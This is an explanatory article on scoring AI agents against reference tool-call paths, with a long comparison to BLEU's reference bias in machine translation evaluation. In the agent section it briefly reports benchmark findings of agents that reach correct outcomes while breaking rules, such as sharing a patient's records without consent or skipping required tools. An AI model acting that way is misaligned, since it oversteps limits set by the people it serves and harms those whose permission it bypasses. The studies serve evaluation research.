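# When grading AI agents against a reference path penalises valid alternatives

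## What it means to grade an agent against a reference path

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, using the result of each step to choose the next, until it stops and reports back. A common way to test an agent is to compare its steps with a reference path, which someone recorded or wrote in advance as correct. This comparison takes few resources and can show where a run went wrong. But many tasks have several correct paths, and an agent that takes one that differs from the reference can lose credit for correct work. Machine translation researchers met this problem long before such agents existed, because they also score systems against reference answers and a sentence usually has more than one good translation.

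### Trajectories and references

Agents act through tools, which are functions, such as a database search or a payment service, that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. Each request is a *tool call*, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, for example refund(order 118, $40). A *trajectory* is the ordered record of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt at a task. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) represent each step as the model's thought, the tool it chose, the input it gave the tool, and the resulting observation. The matching rules below compare only the tool and, sometimes, its input.

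A *reference trajectory* is a trajectory recorded or written in advance as correct. A grader compares other trajectories with it. A *valid alternative* is an action or path that differs from the reference but still completes the task without breaking its rules.

Suppose a shop asks its agent to refund order 118 and email the customer. The test's author wrote down a reference path of four calls: find_customer, list_orders, refund, send_email. Agent X already has the order number, so it calls get_order(118), refund and send_email. It completes the task, refunding the right amount and emailing the customer. Agent Y makes the same four calls as the reference, in the same order, but fails the task because it enters the wrong amount in refund. In the calls each agent shares with the reference, all other arguments match.

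### The matching rules

Libraries for testing agents offer much the same few rules. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has a *strict* mode that requires the same tool calls as the reference in the same order. X fails at the first call. The *unordered* mode requires the same calls in any order, with no extras. X fails because it omits two of the reference's calls, find_customer and list_orders, and adds get_order. In *superset* mode, the agent must make all the reference's calls and may add others, so X fails because of the same two omissions. In *subset* mode, the agent may leave out calls but may not make any that aren't in the reference. X's omissions are allowed, but it fails because get_order is not in the reference.

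Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* describes a slightly different set. Besides exact match, it has an *in-order* rule, which requires every reference call in the right sequence but allows extra calls in between, and an *any-order* rule, which requires the same calls in any sequence and also allows extra ones. Google's any-order rule therefore corresponds to LangChain's superset mode, not its unordered mode, despite the similar names. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* follows Google's definitions. X fails all of these rules too, because each requires find_customer.

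Y's result depends on whether the grader compares arguments. In *AgentEvals*, the library behind LangChain's modes, two calls match by default only if all their arguments are identical, so Y fails because the amount is wrong. Developers have good reasons to loosen this rule (one agent writes "san francisco" where the reference has "San Francisco"), and one setting ignores arguments altogether, which lets Y pass every mode. The trajectory rule in Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* compares only tool names, so Y gets a perfect score there as well. Pydantic supplies a separate check on arguments, which its documentation illustrates with a refund. But the example lists only the order number as an expected argument, and by default the check ignores any argument the developer did not list, so Y would pass that check too unless the developer added the amount.

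Other rules give a number instead of a pass or fail. If the agent makes *n* calls, the reference has *m*, and *k* of them agree, then *step precision* is *k*/*n*, the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and *step recall* is *k*/*m*, the share of the reference's calls that the agent made. Some libraries combine the two as F1, which equals 2*k*/(*n* + *m*). X has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 2/4 and an F1 of 0.57. Y, with arguments checked, gets 3/4 on all three. Y therefore outscores X even when the grader detects the wrong refund amount, because the bad refund counts as one bad step among four. These measures are still in use. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) scores tool-using agents by the recall and precision of their calls against ground-truth calls.

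The remaining rule, step-by-step comparison with a recorded demonstration, is common for agents that operate phone and computer screens. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. At each step, the grader shows the model the recorded history up to that point, usually as static screenshots, asks for the next action, and compares the answer with what the demonstrator did. *Type match* requires the same kind of action, such as a click or a scroll, and *exact match* also requires the right details. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), for instance, a click succeeds if it lands inside the target element's box, typed text must match the annotation, and a scroll must go in the annotated direction. *GUI-Libra* (2026) points out that this kind of scoring credits only the single demonstrated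 action.

In the shop's task, X first proposes get_order(118). The grader marks a miss and continues as though X had called find_customer, so X now has a customer record it never requested. If X proposes get_order(118) again, it gets another miss. By the third step the recording has supplied a list of orders, and X issues the refund and then sends the email, for two matches out of four. Y matches on all four steps by name and on three by exact match. After Y's wrong refund, the recording continues with the right one, so the mistake doesn't affect the next step.

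| Rule | X | Y, names only | Y, names and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact order | fail | pass | fail |
| In order, extra calls allowed | fail | pass | fail |
| Any order, no extra calls | fail | pass | fail |
| Superset (any order, extra calls allowed) | fail | pass | fail |
| Subset | fail | pass | fail |
| Step precision | 2/3 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Step recall | 2/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Step by step along the recording | 2/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |

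Any of these results can be used to compute a *match score*, the share of steps or runs that agree with the reference under a stated matching rule. The rule matters because Y's score on the same trajectory ranges from zero to perfect depending on which rule is used.

### Why anyone grades the path

One response to X and Y is to stop grading paths. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* comes close to this. It calls checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee, and it generally prefers to grade what the agent produced. End-state grading checks the result an agent leaves behind, such as a database record. It would pass X and fail Y, provided the check covers the amount.

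But the same guide also recommends partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, yet a check for the refund alone scores them equally. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) describes two farm robots that both miss their goal, one because of a single wrong call at the end and the other after wandering through unsafe operations. Partial credit is more informative in some cases than in others. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), a test on geographic-data tasks, agents covered 68–83% of the required operations but solved only 12–33% of the tasks. The same three models led on both measures, and the correlation was 0.99, so the path score did little to change which model looked best. It did show that the agents mostly performed the right operations and still got the output wrong.

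Diagnosis is probably the least controversial use of a reference path. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) notes that a wrong final answer can come from the wrong tool, the wrong order or the wrong parameters. The answer alone does not show which. A right answer can also mislead, because a model may call the wrong tools and then answer from memory. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* splits each run into finding the right tool, calling it, and calling it with the right arguments. Agent Y's developer would learn from this breakdown that only the last stage failed.

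Paths also show steps that an agent should never have taken. Michelakis and colleagues describe a banking agent that makes a wrong transfer and then reverses it. The final balance is correct, but an outage between the two calls would have left the wrong transfer in place. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) checked runs that ended in the correct state and found at least one violation in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and in as many as 78% of a Mistral model's successes on airline tasks. These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which examined runs with a perfect end-state score, describes agents that did sums in their own text instead of calling the required calculator, and agents that sent the user a message and a tool call at the same time. Both break the written protocol, but neither is as serious as a wrong bank transfer.

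An agent can also pass by luck. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 runs in which coding agents passed the tests for a software fix. They classed 10.7% as lucky because the agent had retried blindly, undone its own progress, skipped verification or worked in a muddled order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models, a difference that would matter to a developer choosing an agent for a large codebase. But the scoring formula behind the label gives 65% of its weight to resemblance to other passing runs on the same task, so a sensible run can lose points just for being unusual.

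Lastly, LangChain describes matching as deterministic and fast, with no call to a second language model, so a developer can run it on every code change. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) uses exact match by default, and ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* lists regression testing among its uses. A regression test checks whether an update changed the agent's behaviour, so a mismatch is worth investigating even if the new path proves valid.

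### When the path is part of the task

Whether X deserves credit depends on the shop's refund policy, which the reference does not contain. If the policy requires staff to look up the customer before paying any refund, X broke a rule and its path is not a valid alternative. Otherwise, X did the same job in fewer calls. The four-call reference is the same in either case, because a recorded path does not separate the steps the task requires from the steps its author happened to take.

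In some tasks the path is part of the specification. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses 47 simulated cases, built from real ones, in which an advocate helps a patient obtain care, such as a new walker. The agent must have the patient's consent before it shares records, and it must confirm facts before it acts on them. Sharing records without consent wrongs the patient even if the walker arrives. Across 14 models and 1,974 runs, 921 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. The most common fault was missing permission, in 164 runs.

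In Vasudevan and colleagues' work, expert advocates reviewed a canonical set of steps for each case, but the grader does not require the agent to follow them. It checks each action against rules on permission, evidence and prohibited actions, and accepts any route that satisfies those rules and reaches an allowed outcome. A task can therefore limit which paths are acceptable without requiring a particular one. Strict matching suits the narrower case where the steps must happen in a set order, such as LangChain's example of a policy lookup before the agent authorises an action.

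In other tasks, the recorded path is only one way to reach the goal. Valid paths can differ in trivial ways. *EnvFactory* (2026) mentions independent read-only calls made in a different order, and searches that set a different limit on the number of results. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises strict checks for simple tasks with one optimal solution, but warns against requiring a rigid tool sequence for complex tasks, where the model may take an unexpected but correct path. Test designers can also reduce the number of alternative paths in advance. To keep the comparison unambiguous, He and colleagues removed duplicate tools, such as several services that all search for flights. In the shop example, that might mean deleting get_order, which would protect the score by removing the shortcut that X used.

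How much harm a reference does in such tasks depends on its *coverage*, which is the share of valid runs that the reference set accepts. Suppose that agents complete the refund properly 100 times, 60 times by the recorded path and 40 times by X's. Under exact matching, coverage is 60%, and adding X's path would raise it to 100%. Coverage depends on both the reference set and how often agents take each path, so a new model that prefers get_order would lower it even if the benchmark stayed the same.

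Kim and colleagues call annotating every valid trajectory prohibitively expensive, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *DynSTEER* that existing trajectory evaluators mostly rely on a single reference path. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) reports that datasets for screen-operating agents also mostly rely on one, and that human checkers often give higher scores than path matching does.

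### The parallel with translation

Translations are also usually scored against one reference, although a source sentence has many correct translations. A metric such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a system's output shares with the reference, gives less credit to a good translation in different words. A faithful paraphrase is like Agent X, and a sentence that copies the reference but gets one crucial number wrong is like Agent Y. Sample code in Google Cloud's documentation requests BLEU for an agent's reply and exact match for its trajectory in the same evaluation. In both translation and agent evaluation, the concern is *reference bias*, a grader's tendency to favour outputs that resemble the reference over equally good ones that do not.

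The comparison with translation is limited because an agent's action changes what it sees next, whereas a source sentence stays the same whatever the translator writes. Once X has called get_order(118), it has the order and doesn't need a list of the customer's other orders. One early choice can therefore take a run away from the reference for several steps, all of them sensible given what the agent has seen. It can even put the agent in a situation for which the reference has no next step, while an unusual word in a translation only loses some overlap with the reference. Comparison along a recording avoids this drift only by assuming, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, that observations are static and the agent is still on the reference trajectory.

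## The 2005 translation evaluation in which the top-rated entry came sixth

Researchers at IBM developed BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) because human evaluation was too slow and costly to repeat after every change to a translation system. It soon became the field's standard metric. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used it in a yearly contest between translation systems, and also had people rate some of the entries. In 2005, the Arabic-to-English entry that people rated highest came sixth out of seven when ranked by BLEU. A year later, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn used this result and an experiment of their own to argue that the field relied too heavily on BLEU.

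### How BLEU works

BLEU checks how many of a translation's *n-grams*, or runs of *n* neighbouring words, also occur in a human reference translation, for runs of one to four words. One sentence from the 2005 contest describes a man called Orejuela on his way to a plane. The machine's version starts "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends "which will to Miami, Florida". The sentence had four reference translations, one of which starts "Orejuela appeared calm while being escorted to the plane".

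The machine's version has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 15 of them match. "When" and "taken" don't occur in any reference, and the second comma doesn't match because no reference has more than one. BLEU counts a word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. This limit, known as *clipping*, stops a system from raising its score by repeating a common word. The machine's version also matches on 10 of 17 pairs, 5 of 16 triples and 3 of 15 runs of four, so the four precisions are .83, .59, .31 and .2. For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matches from every sentence before dividing.

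BLEU then takes the *geometric mean* of the four precisions by multiplying them and taking the fourth root, which here gives about 0.42. If any of the four is zero, the score is zero. Coughlin (2003), in *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality*, points out that a three-word sentence identical to its reference scores zero on its own, because it contains no four-word sequence. BLEU therefore makes much more sense for a test set than for a single sentence.

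Precision alone would favour a system that translated only the words it was sure of. BLEU discourages this with a *brevity penalty*, BP, which depends on the output's length *c* and the reference length *r* (where there are several references, the one closest in length counts):

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise

One of the Orejuela references also has 18 words, so the penalty is e⁰ = 1 and the score stays at 0.42. An output of 800 words against a reference length of 1,000 would keep 78% of its score. Scores run from 0 to 1, although many papers multiply them by 100.

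### Scrambled sentences with the same score

The formula ignores where in the sentence a match occurs. The Orejuela sentence has seven places where two neighbouring words form a pair that no reference contains, such as "calm when" and "was taken". Cutting the sentence there leaves eight pieces, and shuffling them cannot lower the score because no matching run crosses a cut. The pieces have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, one of which begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". In general, a sentence of *k* words with *b* matching pairs has (*k* − *b*)! such orders. Callison-Burch and colleagues found translations by one of the best systems in the 2005 contest that had more than 10⁷³ such orders.

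A sentence can also match fragments of different references. One constructed example contains "was being led to the calm as he was would take" and gets the same score as the machine's version. Replacing words that match no reference with other unmatched words doesn't change the score, so "black" and "helicopters" would score the same as "when" and "taken".

These sentences are artificial, and real systems don't shuffle their output at random. There is also less freedom to reorder the words as a translation gets closer to a reference, and if every pair matches, only one order is left. But the examples show that two translations with equal scores can differ enormously in quality, and that BLEU, which gave too little credit to the edited entry in the 2005 contest, can also give too much.

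### The entry that English speakers had edited

Two judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for *fluency* (how good the English is) and *adequacy* (how much of the reference's meaning the sentence conveys). They did not see the Arabic original, so they too relied on a reference translation, but unlike BLEU they could recognise a paraphrase of it.

Linear B, a company in Edinburgh, submitted the entry that human judges rated highest. NIST (2005) gives its official BLEU score as 0.4300, against 0.5131 for Google's leading entry. But Linear B's translations were not fully automatic. Callison-Burch explains in *Linear B System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation Exercise* that English speakers who knew no Arabic either corrected the output of the University of Edinburgh's system or chose among possible translations of each phrase and then edited the result. They could guess the meaning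 of unclear passages from the rest of the article and look up names on Google. In one article about Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's organisation, the automatic headline began "The Group Include Blue Whiting" and the edited one began "Mussab Group Claims Credit". Callison-Burch was at Linear B when he wrote this description, so the later critique of the metric drew on a case in which his own company's entry had received a low BLEU score.

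The other six entries were all fully automatic *phrase-based statistical systems*, which learn from existing translations how short phrases are usually translated. They were trained on the same collection of texts, and most had settings chosen to maximise BLEU.

NIST called Linear B's entry "not directly comparable" with the others because its editors had access to information from after the cut-off date for training data. That is a good reason to keep it out of the contest's ranking, but it doesn't explain the low score, because BLEU is meant to measure the quality of a translation however it was produced. The BLEU scores did reflect some of the improvement from editing, since Edinburgh's unedited system scored only 0.3970, but far less of it than the judges' ratings did.

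Researchers often check a metric by computing R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the metric's scores account for. With all seven entries, R² was 0.14 for adequacy and 0.002 for fluency. Without Linear B, it was 0.87 and 0.742. Removing one entry therefore makes BLEU look rather good instead of nearly useless. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that outliers often lead to falsely confident conclusions about a metric, and with only six or seven points, neither set of results is much evidence about BLEU in general. The evidence that BLEU misjudged Linear B is stronger because it doesn't depend on the correlation.

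One example shows how this happened. In one reference translation, Iran announced that Kharazi "would boycott the conference" after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling in Iraq's affairs". In Linear B's version, Iran announced that Kharazi (spelled "Kharrazi") "will not attend the conference". The system that came second by BLEU produced "Kharazi's statements to the conference because of the Jordanian King", which has no verb and omits the boycott.

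| | Matching words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | Adequacy (two judges) | Fluency (two judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-placed system | 27 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Linear B | 24 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |

Before any brevity penalty, these counts give the second-placed system's sentence a BLEU score of about 0.6 and Linear B's about 0.57. Callison-Burch and colleagues attribute Linear B's lower score to synonyms: "will not attend" instead of "would boycott", and "interfering" instead of "meddling". But the second-placed system also wrote "interfering", so of these two only "will not attend" can explain the difference. Linear B's "Monarch" may also contribute, since the other sentence has "King", like the reference.

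### A rule-based system against two statistical ones

An entry with human help is unusual, so Callison-Burch and colleagues looked for the same effect between automatic systems. They compared French-to-English translations of European Parliament proceedings by statistical systems and by Systran, a commercial product that translated by rules instead of learning from examples.

They trained one statistical system on the full collection, about 14–15 million words per language, and several more on smaller portions. From the smaller systems they picked one trained on 1/64 of the data, because its BLEU score on 2,000 test sentences was only slightly higher than Systran's. If BLEU were a good guide, people should have found this system about as good as Systran. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each of the three systems for fluency and adequacy, and scored Systran well above what its BLEU score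 predicted. This was a *misranking*, in which the metric placed the worse of two systems above the better one.

The statistical systems had learned from parliamentary proceedings and so had picked up the standard phrases that the references also use, which gave them an advantage that had little to do with quality. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) provides a way to check how much this mattered, though Koehn also worked on the Systran experiment, so it is not a fully independent replication. Koehn and Monz ran a contest with two kinds of test text, parliamentary speeches and newspaper-style editorials, and scored BLEU against a single reference. Systran and a statistical system from the University of Valencia both competed in three translation directions. In the table, BLEU is on the 100-point scale, and adequacy is relative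 to the judge's average rating for the competing translations of the same sentence.

| Direction and text | BLEU, Systran | BLEU, Valencia | Adequacy, Systran | Adequacy, Valencia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English, speeches | 21.44 | 24.10 | −0.08 | −0.76 |
| German–English, speeches | 15.86 | 18.08 | −0.05 | −0.55 |
| English–German, speeches | 9.84 | 13.37 | −0.08 | −0.84 |
| French–English, editorials | 19.42 | 15.55 | +0.19 | −0.76 |
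| German–English, editorials | 15.56 | 11.78 | +0.30 | −0.64 |
| English–German, editorials | 10.78 | 6.55 | +0.47 | −0.94 |

People preferred Systran in all six rows, usually by a wide margin. BLEU reversed the order in all three translation directions on speeches and in none on editorials. This fits Koehn and Monz's suspicion that BLEU is very sensitive to jargon and gives no credit for synonyms that people would accept. They note that this can't be the whole explanation, because BLEU still underrated Systran on some editorials. From German to English, Systran had the highest average adequacy of ten systems (though its lead was within the margin of error) but came eighth by BLEU.

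The misranking on speeches was also small. From French to English, people ranked Systran ninth of ten and BLEU ranked it tenth, so BLEU wrongly put only Valencia's system above it. This error would not have hurt a developer choosing the best system, but Systran's score, 9 points below the leader's, could have badly misled one deciding whether rule-based translation was worth pursuing.

In the next year's contest, the disagreement did affect first place. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) report in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* that Systran's entries took 32% of the first places in the human evaluation but only 2% under the eleven automatic metrics, which included BLEU. By then Systran had worked with the University of Edinburgh to add a statistical step that corrected its rule-based output, so this result is for a hybrid system.

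### Where BLEU and people agreed

BLEU had not become the standard without evidence. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, compared it with human ratings on translations into English from French, Japanese, Spanish and Chinese. In each language, four to six machine systems had human ratings, and the correlation between BLEU and adequacy was between 0.95 and 0.98. (A correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an R² of about 0.9.)

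Coughlin used a larger set of comparisons at Microsoft. Each compared the company's system with an older version of itself or a commercial rival on the same sentences, usually with six or seven raters and with only one reference per sentence. BLEU scores and human ratings favoured the same system in 59 of 62 comparisons. In two of the other three, the systems' human scores differed by less than 0.01 on a four-point scale, so BLEU made at most one sizeable error.

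That is a strong record, but most of the texts were computer manuals and support documents. Their editors enforce a consistent vocabulary, which allows fewer valid alternatives. The raters also relied on the reference. They weren't experts in computing, they saw each sentence without context, and they rarely gave top marks to a translation that differed from the reference. In the English-to-Spanish tests, 69% of the sentences with a perfect average rating were identical to it. Coughlin describes the raters as behaving like "expensive, slow versions of BLEU". Some of the agreement between BLEU and the raters may therefore reflect a shared bias.

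Three years before the Systran experiment, she also mentioned very preliminary evidence that statistical systems got higher BLEU scores than commercial systems that humans rated similarly.

### Is BLEU safe only between similar systems?

Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to a single system, tuning a system's settings, and comparing systems that work in similar ways. They advised against using it to compare very different systems, or to detect improvements that are rare in the test text or that BLEU models badly.

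The warning holds up well, but similarity between systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for BLEU to rank them correctly. In Koehn and Monz's contest, Systran came first against six statistical systems on English-to-French editorials, both by BLEU and with the judges. Doddington found that BLEU scored all seven professional translators in the Chinese test above all six machines, although professionals and machines translate very differently. A large difference in quality can evidently outweigh a difference in style, but it doesn't always. *The limits of n-gram translation evaluation metrics* (2003) reports that some machine translations into German outscored professional ones on the Bible and *Tom Sawyer*. Literary translators have more freedom in wording than news translators, which would make a reference less reliable for literary texts.

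BLEU did much worse at ranking the professionals against each other. Its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.705 for adequacy and 0.166 for fluency. Doddington suggests this is because good translators differ in subtler ways than machines do. Yet he notes that the human ratings of the professionals were spread about as widely as those of the machines, so the judges did see differences. Another possibility is that skilled translators have more good wordings to choose from, and their BLEU scores depend partly on whether they happen to choose the same wording as the reference.

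The two experiments also leave it unclear why Systran and Linear B's editors scored low. Both worked differently from the statistical systems, but neither had optimised for BLEU. Most of the statistical systems in the 2005 contest had been tuned to maximise it, as had the large system in the Systran experiment. The low scores could come from the difference in method, the difference in tuning, or both. When two systems differ in either way, a small lead on a reference-based score is weak evidence that one is better. The same may be true of agents built on different models.

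Earlier studies had tried to improve translation by working out which sense of an ambiguous word was meant, or by using grammatical structure, and had found no gain in BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested re-evaluating this work with human judges, because BLEU might not have detected a real improvement.

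## Adding more reference translations

If a metric marks down good translations because its reference lacks their wording, the obvious remedy is to add more references. BLEU's inventors meant it to work with several, but most test sets have only one because human translations are expensive. A single sentence's score can depend heavily on which reference is used. In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) compared a system's Czech version of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" with thirteen good references, one at a time, and its BLEU score ranged from 10 to 100.

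Researchers have tried writing down nearly every valid translation of a sentence, asking linguists to reword existing references, and generating paraphrases by machine. All three helped in some tests, but beyond the first few references, the gains depended more on which translations were added than on how many.

### HyTER's networks of interchangeable phrases

Dreyer and Marcu (2012) argued in *HyTER* that metrics like BLEU failed only because they had too few references, not because of how they compared a translation with those references. Given every correct translation of a sentence, a metric could find the one closest to the machine's output and count the changes needed to make them match, which would be zero for a perfect translation.

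Nobody can type out every translation, so the annotators built them from parts. For the Spanish phrase "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator might enter five terms for a prime minister (such as "PM" and "premier"), two ways to give the nationality ("Italian" and "of Italy"), two forms of the name, and three ways to order the title and name. These entries produce 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 versions, which the annotator can reuse inside longer phrases.

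The result is a network in which every *path* from start to end is a complete translation. Here are two annotators' small networks for the same words:

| | Subject | Verb | Degree | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | the level of approval / the approval rate | was | close to / practically | zero |
| Second annotator | the approval level / the approval rate | was | close to / about equal to | zero |

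Each network has four paths. Both include "the approval rate was close to zero", so their union has seven. Dreyer and Marcu also merged networks phrase by phrase, pooling two annotators' options for the same source words if the annotators had at least one option in common. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 paths, including "the approval level was practically zero", which is in neither original network.

The HyTER score is the smallest number of edits that turns the machine's output *x* into any path *y* in the network *Y*, divided by the length of that path:

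edits(*x*, *Y*) = min over *x*′ and *y* of [*d*(*x*, *x*′) + LS(*x*′, *y*)]

HyTER = edits(*x*, *Y*) / number of words in the closest *y*

LS is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into another. The other term allows *x* to be rearranged into *x*′ first, with a penalty of *d*. Allowing reordering made no consistent difference to the results, so the simpler version without it works about as well.

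"The approval rate was nearly zero" is one word away from the closest path, which has six words, so it scores 1/6 (about 0.17), where 0 is perfect. It loses credit only because neither annotator thought of "nearly". "The approval rate was not zero" also scores 1/6, although it means something quite different. HyTER penalises a synonym missing from the network as much as a serious error, so it needs networks that are close to complete.

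### Hundreds of billions of references

Dreyer and Marcu's annotators built networks for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. Native speakers of Arabic or Chinese worked from the original and took about 2 hours per sentence. Native English speakers worked from a good translation, sometimes with three others for inspiration, and took 2.5 hours but built much larger networks. For Arabic, the median network had 770,000 paths when built by a native Arabic speaker and 590 million when built by an English speaker who had the extra translations. Merging everyone's networks phrase by phrase gave medians of 210 billion paths for Arabic and 850 billion for Chinese.

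The test used 82 sentences per language and five translation systems of different types. For Chinese, HyTER ranked the five systems in the same order as human raters. It also agreed with HTER, a measure of how many edits a person makes to correct a system's output. BLEU, Meteor (which gives credit for synonyms) and TERp (which counts edits) got the order wrong.

HyTER's designers hoped for this result, but it rests on five systems in one language pair. In *Automated Paraphrase Lattice Creation for HyTER Machine Translation Evaluation*, Apidianaki, Wisniewski and colleagues later compared the rankings for the Arabic sentences and found that BLEU put the systems in the same order as HyTER.

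Dreyer and Marcu also measured how closely each metric's scores followed HTER, for single sentences and for larger batches:

| Correlation with HTER | BLEU, 1 reference | BLEU, 4 references | HyTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, single sentences | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Chinese, single sentences | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Arabic, 64 sentences | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Chinese, 64 sentences | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

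For single sentences, going from one reference to four brought most of the improvement, and in Arabic four references did slightly better than billions. For batches of 64, one reference was already enough, presumably because chance mismatches with its wording average out across sentences. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a consistent difference in style, which is what hurt Systran in 2006. BLEU can also misrank systems of similar quality despite a correlation of 0.98, as it did with the five Chinese systems.

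### Good translations outside the networks

Dreyer and Marcu found it "somewhat disappointing" that even these networks did not contain every independent human translation. On average, an independent translation was 19% away from the network for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, or about five and eight edits in a 24-word sentence. About half the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the", "this" instead of "that", or a different spelling of a name.

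More annotators would probably not have closed the gap, because adding a third annotator changed the distances by no more than 1%. The path counts are misleading because forty independent choices between two options give over a trillion paths, all of which could share one sentence structure. A translation that starts the sentence differently may be far from all of them.

Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013), in *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, found the same thing in Czech, using a similar tool that also handles Czech grammar. When two translators worked on the same sentence, each typically produced tens or hundreds of thousands of versions, but on average only 4.4% of the combined set appeared in both. The extra references made BLEU more reliable. On 50 sentences, its correlation with human rankings of translation systems rose from 0.47 with one reference to 0.78 with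 up to 50,000 per sentence, and most of that gain came from the first 5,000.

Bojar and colleagues got nearly as high a correlation, 0.72, on the same 50 sentences when their only reference was a corrected version of one system's output. That system resembled those in the test, so its corrected output was close to theirs, and a mismatch was more likely to be a real error. However, such a reference may favour the system it came from.

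Apidianaki and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the number of paths matters little. They built networks automatically by replacing single words with synonyms, which gave a median of about 10²⁷ paths for the Arabic sentences. Filtering out doubtful synonyms reduced the median to about 11,000, but the correlation with HTER barely changed, from 0.673 to 0.671. On more recent translations, the automatic version ranked between sixth and tenth of 15 metrics. One reason they suggest is that neural systems make fewer mistakes in word choice, which is all these networks cover.

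### References that read like translations

Human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, and to choose simpler or more literal words than someone writing freely in the target language. Linguists call the result *translationese*. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) argued that references written this way unfairly favour systems that translate the same way. A second translator usually has the same habits, so adding a second reference does little to correct the bias.

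They tested this on the 22 English-to-German systems in the 2019 round of WMT, an annual translation contest. Besides the official reference, they commissioned a second professional translation and had other linguists paraphrase both. In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists made only minor changes, so they were then told to paraphrase "as much as possible", using many synonyms, changing the sentence structure, and starting at a different point if they could. For the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle", the ordinary German translation keeps the English order, while one paraphrase starts with the churches' problems, which silence the bells.

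Freitag and colleagues then checked how well BLEU's ranking of the 22 systems matched the human ranking. They used *Kendall's τ*, which takes the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs.

| References used by BLEU | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Official reference | 0.72 |
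| Second translation | 0.76 |
| Both translations together | 0.75 |
| The better-rated translation of each sentence | 0.78 |
| Paraphrase of the official reference | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 0.77 |
| Both paraphrases together | 0.79 |
| All four together | 0.75 |

The 22 systems form 231 pairs, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means BLEU ranked about eight more pairs correctly. Using both paraphrases was no better than using the best one alone, and adding the two ordinary translations made the result worse. BLEU gives credit for a match with any reference, so the ordinary translations restored the advantage for translationese that the paraphrases had removed.

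The improvement probably came from no longer rewarding stock phrases. With the official reference, the most frequent four-token match in the top-rated system's output was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were phrases that carry more of the meaning, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Accuracy doesn't explain the improvement, because human raters gave the official reference 85.3 out of 100 and its paraphrase only 81.8, although Freitag and colleagues suspect that a restructured sentence is harder to rate fairly.

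Among the seven systems that people rated highest, BLEU ranked that system, which came from Facebook, sixth with the official reference and first with the paraphrase. BLEU also ranked it first when using the better-rated ordinary translation of each sentence, so this error could also be corrected without paraphrasing.

### Three systems that only paraphrases ranked correctly

Ordinary references failed completely in a second experiment, in which Freitag and colleagues compared three English-to-German systems. The first learned only from pairs of English and German sentences. The second used *automatic post-editing*, in which another model rewrites the output in more natural German. The third used *back-translation*, which adds German texts paired with their English machine translations to the training data. People liked the third system best and the first least.

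| Scores | Sentence pairs only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, official reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, better-rated of two translations | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| BLEU, best-rated of all four versions | 27.2 | 25.8 | 27.5 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of official reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
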